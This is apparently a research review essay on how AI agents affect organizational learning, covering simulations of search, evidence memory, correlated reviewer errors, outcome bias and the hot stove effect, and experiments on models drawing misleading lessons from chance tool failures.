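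A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 positions, winning or losing points on each move. The player sees only the moves available from the current position. A player who always takes the best immediate reward can win 200 points a move, or 2,000 at most. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 reaches moves worth 400 each, and can finish with 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. Almost nobody finds this route, because it means choosing a loss when a gain is available.

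Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines had learned the puzzle by trial and error, making many random moves early in training. They too picked up the cautious method first and found the better one only after more practice. From the second generation on, all players were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and studied and copied that player's solutions to four networks. Each then solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

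Nine of the 15 groups with machines had players using the better method in every later generation. The other six learned it from the machines and then lost it. In the all-human groups, one player out of 600 discovered the method and four others learned it from that player. Even in the last generation, three steps removed from anyone who had watched a machine, players in the machine groups scored higher on average than players in the all-human groups. In each generation after the first, about 30 to 50 percent of players in the machine groups explained in writing that one should accept losses, so they understood the idea and were not just copying moves.

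According to Brinkmann and colleagues, a machine's discovery lasts only if people would find it hard to make themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can easily see its advantage. A computer simulation supported the last condition. Machines left a lasting improvement when simulated players learned from the best scorer they could see, but not when the players learned from a random player.

The 60 percent figure does not estimate what would happen in a company, because the final puzzle's difficulty fell in a favorable middle range. In pilot experiments, people found easier methods without help and could not pass on longer and more exact ones. The puzzle's scores were also prompt and accurate. By contrast, superstitious learning does harm when it is hard to choose whom to learn from, as it would be in a company that promotes managers for having been in a good market.

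### Why a wider search helps

The puzzle has one trap and one way out of it, whereas a company makes many decisions that affect one another. Researchers study that problem with NK landscapes, where a firm's payoff is the average of N contributions, one for each of its choices:

F(x) = (1/N) × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_N(x)]

Here x is the firm's whole combination of choices. Each contribution depends on one choice and on K of the others, and the program usually draws the values at random. If K is above zero, a firm can get stuck.

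Suppose a furniture maker is deciding whether to build to order and whether to sell online. Doing neither earns 6, building to order alone earns 4, selling online alone earns 3, and doing both earns 8. A firm that does neither and tries one change at a time will find that each change lowers its earnings. It has reached a local peak, a combination that no single change improves, and will never discover that doing both earns more.

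Such traps can be very common. When K is at its maximum, N − 1, the payoff of each combination is effectively a separate random draw. A combination is a local peak if it beats its N neighbors, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). With ten choices, about 93 of the 1,024 combinations are local peaks. If an agent can compare every combination that differs from its current one in up to three choices, a peak must beat 175 others instead of 10, and only about six peaks remain where the agent can get stuck.

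This simplest form of the argument for wide search assumes that the agent can tell how good an untried combination is. An agent can often test a software design by running it, but to redesign a sales organization it has to rely on forecasts. In Neshenko and Ryall's market, forecasts kept good options from being tried.

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, divided such a problem between a person and an AI system. The AI always has more choices to consider than the person. A parameter C sets how many of the first searcher's choices the second searcher starts from. When the two work on separate tasks, the AI usually makes the person's search less valuable. When they work in sequence, results are best if a capable person goes first and the AI builds on that person's work. If the AI goes first, results get worse once the tasks depend heavily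 on each other.

In the same study, an AI that searched at random did better than the systematic one at building on the work of a weak human searcher, because it was not limited by the person's poor starting choices. This resembles Levitt and March's point about useful accidents. The benefit shrank quickly as the search space grew.

These results deserve less weight than the labels suggest, because Sen and Jakkaraju designed the AI to search widely. Their simulated person makes each new choice by a weighted vote of earlier choices, with recent ones meant to count more, while their "optimizing" AI counts all earlier choices equally. Few managers decide this way, and today's agents don't either, so the ranking of person and AI is more a hypothesis than a rule.

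### Learning from a whole field

A firm can also escape a local peak by borrowing from others. Almirall and Tucci (2026) observe in *From Individual to Social Imitation* that young firms in generative AI can combine research, ready-trained models, tools and engineering practices from a field much larger than themselves. They call this social imitation, in which a community compares what many organizations do, turns what recurs into practices that others can adopt, and circulates them.

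1. A hundred firms start from random combinations on an NK landscape with 32 to 96 choices. Each improves one choice at a time until it is stuck.
2. A stuck firm can copy part of the best of ten firms it can observe, or it can take a practice from a shared catalog. The program rebuilds the catalog every round from bundles of choices that recur among the ten best firms.
3. The firm either adopts what it gets blindly or first compares several candidates, five in the main runs. In the second case it works out what each would be worth alongside its own present choices, and adopts the best one only if it is an improvement.
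4. After adopting something, the firm can make a few repairs. All firms have the same budget of moves.

Access to the catalog did not help by itself. Across 69 landscapes, blind use of the catalog was never the single best approach and did no better than blind copying of one successful firm. A practice that suits the ten best firms may clash with the borrowing firm's other choices. Firms that evaluated candidates from the catalog did best in 51 of the 69 landscapes, and their advantage appeared as the choices became more interdependent.

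Most of the immediate gain came from evaluating the candidates. A firm that carefully assessed pieces of a single competitor's approach gained about as much at first as one that used the catalog. But one competitor supplied only about three distinct candidates, while the catalog supplied 27 or more. Careful copying from individual competitors therefore worked best in 31 percent of the smallest landscapes and in only 6 to 8 percent of the larger ones.

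Evaluation can help even when it is rough. On difficult landscapes, Almirall and Tucci found almost no gain from considering more than about eight candidates. Judgments that correlated at 0.5 with a practice's true value to the firm produced roughly half the benefit of perfect evaluation, while uncorrelated judgments produced almost none. Firms that adopted practices without evaluating them gained nothing from being surrounded by firms that did evaluate. The main runs probably overstate the gains, because evaluation in them is free and perfectly accurate.

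The catalog should also include failures. Successful firms' results differ too little to show which of their shared practices helped, so the community has to compare firms that use a practice with firms that don't. This supports the optimists' hope that agents will keep fuller records, since an agent can log its failed runs as easily as its successful ones. But published accounts of business practice mostly cover what worked, so an agent that draws only on those would miss most failures.

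Almirall and Tucci use generative AI only as an illustration, and their model does not represent the AI industry, so applying it to agents is an extrapolation. A language model trained on a great deal of text is something like a catalog, and an agent can also help with the comparison. But the agent would have to know the firm's own situation well enough to judge what fits, and a general language model does not learn that from public text. Copying could also do harm in Almirall and Tucci's model. When every firm copied its best neighbor completely, the firms converged on one solution, and the best result among them was worse.

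### Premises and predictions

The optimistic case depends most on where an agent's beliefs come from. Sturm's machines help because they can be right where the organization is wrong, and a field's pooled experience helps because other firms have made different choices. An agent that has learned only from the company's own manuals and past decisions brings neither benefit. The case also assumes that somebody can recognize a better method, whether through a visible score, a trial or good judgment about fit. The organization has to pay for the setup and let people and agents correct each other.

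If the optimists are right, teams that start using agents should try more methods than comparable teams without them and keep some of the new ones. Staff should be able to explain those methods, and some should stay in use after the company switches the agent off or the people who first learned them leave. In the trading case, a company could check whether people return to options they dropped after only a few bad results.

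The gains should also be largest where results come quickly and luck plays a small part, and small where managers can't tell whether a good year came from their method or from luck. Companies that compare several of an agent's suggestions against their own circumstances should do better than companies that take the first one, and the difference should grow with the number of departments a decision affects. Companies that adopt suggestions untested should do about as well as if they had copied a successful competitor. When a market changes suddenly, companies that both invested in setting up their agents and have staff who still question the official view should adapt faster than companies with only one of these strengths.

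## The case that organizational design decides

The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts both depend on conditions that a company can partly control. The machines in Sturm's simulation helped because they did not learn everything from the official beliefs, and the agents in Neshenko and Ryall's market got stuck because nobody made them try anything else. The third view therefore holds that the same agents can help one organization and harm another, depending on what evidence the organization keeps, who sees whose judgment, and who may change the rules.

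*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this view with a software team whose agents draft changes to a program. Suppose the team starts sending difficult changes to human reviewers and leaves routine ones to automated checks. Half the changes are difficult, and 20 percent of each kind used to contain errors. Under the new rule, the error rate for difficult changes falls to 10 percent. The rate for routine changes might also fall to 10 percent, making the overall rate 10 percent, or it might rise to 50 percent, making the overall rate 30 percent. If the team examines only the difficult changes afterward, its records will look the same in both cases, and it may keep a harmful rule because errors in difficult changes fell.

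### A faster step in a slow process

Faster agents may add little if the rest of the process doesn't change. In Wang's example, a team can draft 4 changes a day, review 5 and integrate 9 into the product. Every change passes through all three steps, so the team finishes 4 a day. Doubling drafting capacity to 8 raises output only to 5, because the reviewers can't handle more. Raising review capacity to 8 adds nothing alone, but doing both raises output to 8.

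The two improvements add 1 and 0 units of output separately but 4 together. This standard bottleneck calculation leaves out rework, uneven quality and changes in demand, but it shows how a company could misjudge its agents. If the company can review only 5 units, the agents raise output by a quarter, and it may conclude that they are not very good. The same agents would have doubled output if the company had already expanded review capacity to 8.

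### How long evidence should count

Wang's first simulation concerns the evidence an organization keeps. The organization chooses among three ways of working on two equally common types of task. The standard way fails on 20 percent of both types, and the broad way on 16 percent of both. The specialized way fails on 8 percent of the first type but 46 percent of the second, or 27 percent overall. The organization does not know these rates. In each of 48 rounds it tests a sample of each method's output, picks a method and uses it for 4,096 tasks. A completed task is worth 1, producing it costs 0.02 and an error costs 3:

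net value per task = 1 − 3 × error rate − 0.02 − cost of testing

Wang combined three environments, three memory rules and six decision rules, and ran each combination 128 times.

- In the first environment the error rates never change. In the second, the specialized way improves to 8 percent on both types before round 25 and becomes the best. In the third, it is that good from the start.
- The organization uses test results from the current round only, from every round so far, or from the current round and the eight before it.
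- Three decision rules fix how the organization samples: almost entirely from the first type, equally from both, or more from the type with more variable results. A fourth drops the worst method partway through testing. A fifth compares the three sampling plans once and keeps the winner, and a sixth repeats that comparison every eight rounds.

An organization that sampled both types equally earned the following net value per task:

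| Evidence used | No change, all rounds | Reversal, all rounds | Reversal, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.452 | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| Every round so far | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.483 |
| Current round and previous eight | 0.479 | 0.576 | 0.722 |

In the unchanging environment, keeping all earlier results raised net value from 0.452 to 0.480. Selection regret, the value lost by not choosing the best method, fell from 0.029 to 0.002. Testing reduced net value by the same amount in both cases, so the whole gain came from better choices. Keeping all results also made up for poor sampling. The organization that drew 95 percent of its samples from the first type chose a method worse than the standard one in 15.8 percent of rounds if it forgot its earlier results, and in 1.0 percent if it kept them all.

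After the reversal, the organization that kept everything hardly adapted at all. This was neither a competency trap nor a hot stove effect, because it went on testing the specialized way in every round. Its mistake was to average the new results with 24 rounds of old ones, in which that method had failed on 46 percent of second-type tasks. The specialized way looks better than the broad one only once this average drops below 24 percent. Leaving chance aside, with new results at 8 percent that takes

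24 × (46 − 24) / (24 − 8) = 33 rounds

and the simulation ended 24 rounds after the change. The delay grows in proportion to the stable period before it, so 100 stable rounds would have led to a delay of about 138. With the eight-round memory, the new results prevail in about the sixth round.

In these figures, letting evidence expire seems to protect against change with little loss. The organization did 0.001 worse with it in the unchanging environment and almost 0.1 better in the other. But the organization got up to 342 new test results every round. A company that opens two shops a year would have very little evidence left if it ignored everything older than a few years.

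### Outdated notes in agent memory

The same question arises for the notes that agents keep. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, notes saying whether each square of an 8-by-8 grid was safe. They then changed some squares, which made about 14 percent of the notes wrong, and had the agent cross the grid. The agent walked into a hole in 74.4 percent of runs with the original notes, although it could read the current state of the whole grid at every step. It did so in 28.0 percent of runs without notes, and in 31.6 percent when a separate check first removed notes that contradicted the grid. The notes could not have helped much here, since a correct note only repeated what the agent could already see.

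The change is often harder to spot in ordinary work. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *STALE* that models often accept an outdated assumption in a user's question and struggle to recognize when one change makes related memories invalid. An agent might record that a customer has moved to Spain but keep quoting the delivery time for the old address.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) warns that deleting old notes too early can remove context an agent still needs, and recommends that people be able to audit and reverse decisions to keep or delete them. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that when one changes, the system can recheck those that depend on it while keeping the old versions as history. Neither proposal corrects a lesson that was wrong from the start because it came from luck, so such lessons need other remedies.

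An agent may also ignore a good note. In a difficult set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system gave the agent the correct, most recent value in 55 trials, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A company that measures only whether its memory system finds the right note will overestimate how much the system helps.

### Copied agreement and shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each err on 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the second copies the first, both are wrong on 10 percent. Yet the copying pair looks better in the records because it always agrees, while the independent pair disagrees on 18 percent of cases.

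Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying, for instance because they run on the same model. Wang's second simulation includes both possibilities. Let q be each agent's error rate, ρ the chance that the agents share a single draw of the dice on a task, so that all are right or all are wrong, and η the chance that a reviewer copies the judgment it sees. With one agent proposing an answer and one reviewing it, the chance that they disagree is

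2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)(1 − η)

Shared errors and copying have the same effect in this formula. When q is 0.1, the agents disagree on 3.6 percent of cases whether there is an 80 percent chance of sharing and no copying, or an 80 percent chance of copying and no sharing. Either way, both agents are wrong on 8.2 percent of cases. Even someone who later learned all the correct answers could not tell from the recorded votes whether the agents had shared errors or copied.

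Blind review can distinguish copying from shared error. A reviewer who has to commit to a judgment before seeing the proposal cannot copy it. If the reviewer had been copying, disagreement returns to 18 percent and both agents are wrong on only 1 percent of cases. Blind review changes nothing if the agents share the same errors. A company can therefore find out which problem it has by hiding the proposal on a random part of the work and checking whether disagreement rises.

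The difference affects how many errors a human reviewer can correct. Suppose a person settles every case on which the two agents disagree and errs 20 percent of the time. If the reviewing agent copies, the final error rate is 8.9 percent (8.2 + 3.6 × 0.2). With blind review it falls to 4.6 percent (1 + 18 × 0.2). The person helps despite being less accurate than either agent, because one agent must be wrong on a disputed case and picking between them at random would be wrong half the time. If the agents share their errors, the rate stays at 8.9 percent with or without blind review.

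Larger groups have the same problem. In Wang's example, one agent proposes, three review, and their errors overlap slightly. When the chance of copying rose from zero to 80 percent, unanimous agreement rose from 69.1 to 91.2 percent of cases, but the error rate of the majority decision also rose, from 3.5 to 9.6 percent. Under blind voting, the error rate stayed at 3.5 percent.

The best role for people depends on how much the agents share their errors. Wang compared arrangements under a fixed budget, assuming that a person costs four times as much as an agent and errs twice as often. When the agents' errors were independent, the most accurate arrangement had one agent propose and six agents review blind. When the agents shared all their errors, the most accurate arrangement had a person propose, one agent review blind and a second person settle disagreements. That arrangement would err on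 7.2 percent of cases, while agents alone would err on 10 percent, however many were used.

This result assumes that people's errors are independent of the agents' and that only agents copy. If the person settling disputes tends to defer to an agent, or asks a similar model for advice, adding that person helps less.

### How common the two problems are

Earlier judgments can bias AI models, even when those judgments are arbitrary or wrong. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade fixed texts, sometimes showing them a low earlier score drawn at random. Seven of the eight gave lower grades when they saw the score. On a company's classification data, seeing a wrong earlier label blocked 48 percent of error corrections and turned about 10 percent of correct judgments into wrong ones. In a follow-up test on the grading task,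 warning the models to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect, so hiding the score seems safer.

Shared errors are harder to remove, because buying agents from several suppliers may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

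*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This measure exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they have never shared information.

Peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, provides evidence from actual work. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how much reviewers of the same paper overlap in the problems they raise. The overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for the 2027 one. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. That does not prove that AI caused the rise, and overlap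 also grew among unflagged reviews. If reviewers consulted similar models, hiding their reports from one another would not restore the lost variety.

### The price of finding out

An organization has to pay for the evidence that distinguishes these cases. In Wang's second simulation, some organizations bought private and later judgments on a sample of tasks, along with the correct answers, and used them to choose among 58 review arrangements. Where copying was common, they reduced their error rate to 1.8 percent. An organization that used three blind agent reviewers throughout and bought no evidence had an error rate of 3.5 percent but earned more per task (0.871 against 0.861) because it avoided the cost of learning.

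The fixed blind arrangement earned more in five of the six environments. In the sixth, people were more accurate than agents, so the fixed arrangement was a poor choice from the start. The result also depends on the number of tasks per round, because each round's evidence cost the same however many tasks it served. By Wang's figures for the high-copying environment, learning would have covered its cost at slightly over 5,000 tasks a round, but each round had only 4,096.

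An organization can learn superstitiously even from complete and accurate data if it misreads the data. Another simulated organization bought the same records but assumed that nobody copied. It took the reviewers' accuracy as a sign that open voting would work well, and ended up with an error rate of 9.8 percent.

### Who may overrule, and who may change the rules

A company may need audits without overrides, or the reverse. An audit measures how well an arrangement works, which can improve later choices, while an override changes the decision in the current case.

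Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five AI agents write market reports on 43 laptops under two conditions, which differed only in whether the manager could order a colleague to redo work or could only comment. Reports were clearer and slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale) when the manager could only comment. Teams whose manager could order rework used 51.5 percent more text-processing capacity, and their reports contained 53 percent more hedging words such as "may". Their first drafts were no worse, so the revisions lowered the quality.

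The researchers conclude that a manager's authority improves work when the manager can verify it and does harm when the manager can only give feedback. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. Both kinds of team got nearly all the checkable specifications right, which left little for a manager to improve, and AI judges scored the rest. A critic with still more power to reject could even halt a simulated firm.

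Wang's first simulation also tested the effect of letting organizations change their own rules. After the reversal, organizations with the eight-round memory that could replace their sampling plan earned 0.0061 more per task than those that always sampled equally. But comparing plans also gave them a large batch of test results at certain times. When Wang gave the same batches to organizations with a fixed plan, the advantage shrank to 0.0019, which could be chance. The right to change plans still helped organizations that kept all their evidence, and it hurt those that kept none. So a company that lets a team redesign its own tests may credit the redesign with a gain that came mostly from looking at more cases.

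### Does "it depends on design" predict anything?

A theory whose answer is "it depends" can explain any result afterward, so it should be judged by what it predicts beforehand. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, under a coordinator, as debating equals, or in a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools and computing budget. The average effect of using a team was almost zero, but the effect varied widely by team and task. Teams under a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, while agents working separately did 70 percent worse than a single agent at planning in a Minecraft-style game.

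The researchers fitted a formula to part of their data and tested it on the rest. It picked the best arrangement 87 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a formula that used only the model's capability and 20 percent for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining 37.3 percent of the variation. A simpler formula based on the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 percent.

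So design does predict which arrangement to choose, at least on familiar kinds of task. The held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting scores on a new benchmark remained difficult. The experiment also measured performance on separate tasks, so it does not show which organizations would learn better over the years.

To make predictions about learning, supporters have to name their design variables before they see the results. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), a simulation study of seven forms of agent organization, lists what each agent can see, how evidence moves, which routines recur, where someone verifies the work and who is accountable. Wang's studies and the experiments above lead to more specific commitments:

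- **Capacity:** speeding up one step raises output only until the next-slowest step becomes the limit.
- **Coverage:** companies that check a random share of routine work notice harmful changes that companies checking only difficult cases miss.
- **Expiry:** keeping all evidence works best while conditions are stable, but the more old evidence a company has, the later it responds to a change.
- **Visibility:** private first judgments reduce errors where reviewers copy one another and do nothing where they share the same errors.
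- **Composition:** where agents share errors, adding a person who judges independently helps more than adding another agent.
- **Authority:** the power to send work back improves it if the reviewer can check the facts, and otherwise mainly adds cost.
- **Rule changes:** letting a team revise its tests helps little unless the revision brings in evidence the team would not otherwise have had.

Pessimists can still argue, with good reason, that an organization has to learn which design works and can make the same errors in choosing one, because a design is itself a routine. A company that reorganizes every two years can't compare its options with fresh data every round, as Wang's simulated organizations could.

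Ordinary company records may not be enough to settle the matter either. Wang tried to reconstruct how three changes to Flask, an open-source web framework, were reviewed. Wang found 56 events in the public records but could not tell from them who had the authority to change the rules, what each reviewer had read beforehand, or whether AI was involved. Wang therefore proposes that companies randomly vary whether reviewers see a proposal before they commit to a judgment, and record both their first and final answers.

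## Do AI agents draw lessons from luck?

Luck can make a good method fail or a bad one work, so any organization that learns from results will sometimes draw the wrong lesson. The three views differ on whether agents make this worse. An agent can read hundreds of past results before each decision, which should protect it from overreacting to the latest one. But it can write a lesson after a single unlucky run and pass that lesson to every other agent in the company.

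### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore a result once they know it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles for money, and told them the outcomes. The students rated the same thinking as better when the outcome was good. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker could have known.

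In ordinary life, a bad result can be a fair reason to suspect a decision, because the decision maker may have overlooked something. But the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result gave them no new evidence about the quality of the thinking. The first of the five original experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and found the same bias.

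### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

The hot stove effect can arise without a psychological bias of this kind. It is named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterward will not jump even on a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that the effect follows from repeating whatever has worked, and that it discourages risky and new options most. A risky option is more likely to start badly, and a new one has no earlier record to offset a bad start.

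Denrell and March also found that the hot stove effect is weaker in organizations that learn slowly or imprecisely, or recall their experience less reliably. But such organizations also stick with options that really are poor. Agent memory tends to be fast and exact, so by this argument it should strengthen the effect, unless something else about agents offsets it.

The original theory assumed that a bad impression leads to complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that beliefs become biased even if a bad impression only reduces the number of further trials. Suppose the performance of a university's graduates averages 0, which is also a firm's norm, with a standard deviation of 1. The firm hires two of them, then hires ten more if the first two average above 0 but only one more if they average below 0.

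- After a lucky start of +1, the firm can expect an average over all twelve hires of 2/12, or about 0.17.
- After an unlucky start of −1, it can expect an average over all three hires of −2/3, or about −0.67.

The unlucky start leaves four times as large an error. Over all possible starts, the firm's final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59 percent of such firms end up underrating the university. When the firm decides by whether the first results beat the true average, the size of the error is

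bias = −σ√k · (h − l) / [√(2π) · (k + l)(k + h)]

Here k is the number of first trials, h and l are the numbers of further trials after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation. The error grows with σ, so the firm misjudges erratic options most. It disappears if h equals l, that is, if the firm fixes the number of trials in advance. It also shrinks as trials accumulate.

Better statistics help only partly. A learner who updates by Bayes' rule gives less weight to small samples, and the beliefs of many such learners are correct on average. But in Denrell's simulations, between 53 and 58 percent of them still ended up with a belief that was too low, depending on how noisy the results were. They held that belief with less confidence because it was based on few trials. A note that a tool is unreliable usually leaves out the number of trials, so the next reader cannot judge how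 much to trust it.

Computer programs have the same problem when they choose their own trials. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proved that when several standard learning algorithms collect data, each option's recorded average is expected to be lower than its true value. In the paper's smallest example, a program tries two tools once each and gives the third trial to whichever did better, or to the first tool if they tie. If both tools really work 80 percent of the time, the first tool's recorded success rate will average 73.6 percent and the second's 78.4 percent. In larger simulations, an algorithm that favored little-tested options had a smaller bias than one that always used the option with the best record so far.

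To avoid the hot stove effect, even an agent that keeps accurate records therefore has to retry options that did badly in a few trials.

### A hundred memories or one

Suppose a tool works 80 percent of the time, and an agent drops it for good if it fails on first use. If a hundred agents each try the tool and keep separate memories, about 20 will drop it. If all hundred share one memory and rely on a single trial, there is a 20 percent chance that they all drop it and an 80 percent chance that none do.

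The expected number of agents that drop the tool is 20 whether they have separate memories or share one. With separate memories, though, about 80 agents keep producing evidence that the tool works, and somebody can compare their results with those of the other 20. If the agents share a memory and have bad luck, they all drop the tool and no one produces that evidence. March's organization lost true beliefs in a similar way when its members all adopted the official view.

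The danger is greater if any agent can write to the shared memory and a single failure at any time bans the tool. The chance of a ban within the first ten runs across all agents is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Separate memories only delay the damage under this rule, since each agent has the same 89 percent chance of dropping the tool during its own first ten runs.

Sharing can also prevent the error if the agents share counts of successes and failures instead of conclusions. After each of the hundred agents has used the tool once, the shared record contains 100 results, and the recorded success rate will almost always be between 70 and 90 percent. An agent working alone would need 100 runs to learn as much. Whether a shared memory spreads bad luck or averages it out therefore depends largely on what the company lets agents write in it.

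### Which step deserves the credit

An agent's task often takes many steps, with a clear result only at the end. Deciding how much each step contributed is called the credit assignment problem. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, studied it with a learning method from artificial intelligence. Their simulated organization has ten switches, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings earns anything. In each period it flips one switch or leaves them all alone, and it updates the value of each move as follows:

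new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (reward + g × value of the best next move)

The learning rate a was 0.2. If g is 0, the organization credits only the move that reaches the solution. If g is 0.9, it also credits moves that lead to positions it already considers promising, so value gradually spreads backward from the solution. After 100 attempts from random starting points, an organization with g at 0.9 needed about 22 periods to find the solution, compared with about 192 with g at 0.

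Crediting many earlier moves at once works less well. The first successful attempt takes more than 1,000 periods on average, and most of its moves are aimless. An organization that credits the last 30 moves improves quickly and then levels off, and one that credits only a single step back eventually overtakes it. The first organization has learned to repeat aimless moves, which is superstitious learning even though every result it recorded was true.

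Agents that write lessons from a whole transcript risk the same superstitious learning. A coding agent might read the manual, rename three files, rerun the tests and pass, then store all these steps as the way to fix that kind of bug. Unlike most organizations, it could easily repeat the job without renaming the files, but only if it considers doing so.

Periodically wiping an agent's memory is probably not a good remedy when the work is a long sequence of steps. Turnover helped the organization in March's model but always hurt the one that Denrell and colleagues simulated. Knowing the right step is of little use if whoever takes the next one doesn't know how to continue.

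### What models do after a failure

These theories do not settle how language models react to results, but early experiments found some human-like tendencies. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports experiments in which models chose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. The models valued a payoff partly by how it compared with the others available at the time. Spelling out those comparisons improved their choices among familiar sets of options but worsened them when the options appeared in new sets.

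Small models can make the opposite of the hot stove error. In one test reported in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six models became more likely to write a tool call after they saw it fail. When the models always chose the most likely text, they wrote the exact same call in 19 percent of cases after seeing it fail, compared with 0 percent before. They were mostly copying a call already in their input, and the error message made little difference.

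Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested eleven recent models in a setting where the right choice was known. A program generated 256 small worlds, each with a recurring job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools for doing it. A log showed how each tool had done in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had worked 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent, so one more result could not change which was better. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2 percent) and the other in 145 (60.4 percent). Another failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 83.8 percent.

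A model first read the transcript of a scripted run, in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or met a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has one instruction for successes and another for failures. Next, a fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of that run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. The memory item was one of four things:

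- the lesson from that run
- the lesson the model had written when the same choice had the opposite result
- a true but irrelevant fact about the job
- an order to use the worse tool, with no reason given

The models gave 90,084 valid answers, including those for two remedies described below. They named the worse tool this often:

| Earlier run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from opposite result | Irrelevant fact | Order to use worse tool |
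|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Better tool worked | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Worse tool worked | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

Almost all the models that were shown an irrelevant fact chose the better tool, even though they were also shown that it had just failed. So the bad result alone hardly misled them. Models went wrong when they were shown the result together with a lesson that a model had drawn from it. After a success, the failure lesson did almost no harm, with an error rate of 0.2 percent.

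A model that read the failure lesson in effect read about the failure twice, so the repetition, and not only the advice, may have influenced it. Nakayashiki did not include a memory item that only restated the failure, which would have separated the two effects.

Some of the harmful lessons were quite sensible. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this lesson to a new run and started with the worse tool. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance" and recommended staying with the better tool. Nakayashiki did not measure how common either kind of lesson was.

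In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In those worlds, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points in the other worlds. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is still broken, so switching is not clearly foolish. Only the 4-point increase therefore clearly reflects error, though the lesson added no new evidence in either case.

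### Why lucky successes did less harm

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. The models named that tool in 0.4 percent of answers after a lesson and 0.3 percent after an irrelevant fact. This resembles the hot stove effect, but the cause must be different, because Nakayashiki's models never used either tool and so could not correct an overly good impression.

The log probably explains part of this, since it clearly favored the better tool and gave a model little reason to trust the other. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain more. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that, which encourages a change even if the decision was right. The scripted agent also gave a reason only when it chose the better tool. Without a log, an agent might well keep using a bad tool that worked the first time.

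### Large differences between models

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One was a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend something else only if the decision had been unsound. The other was a single instruction for successes and failures alike, which told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one this often:

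| Model | Original instructions | With the note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
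| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

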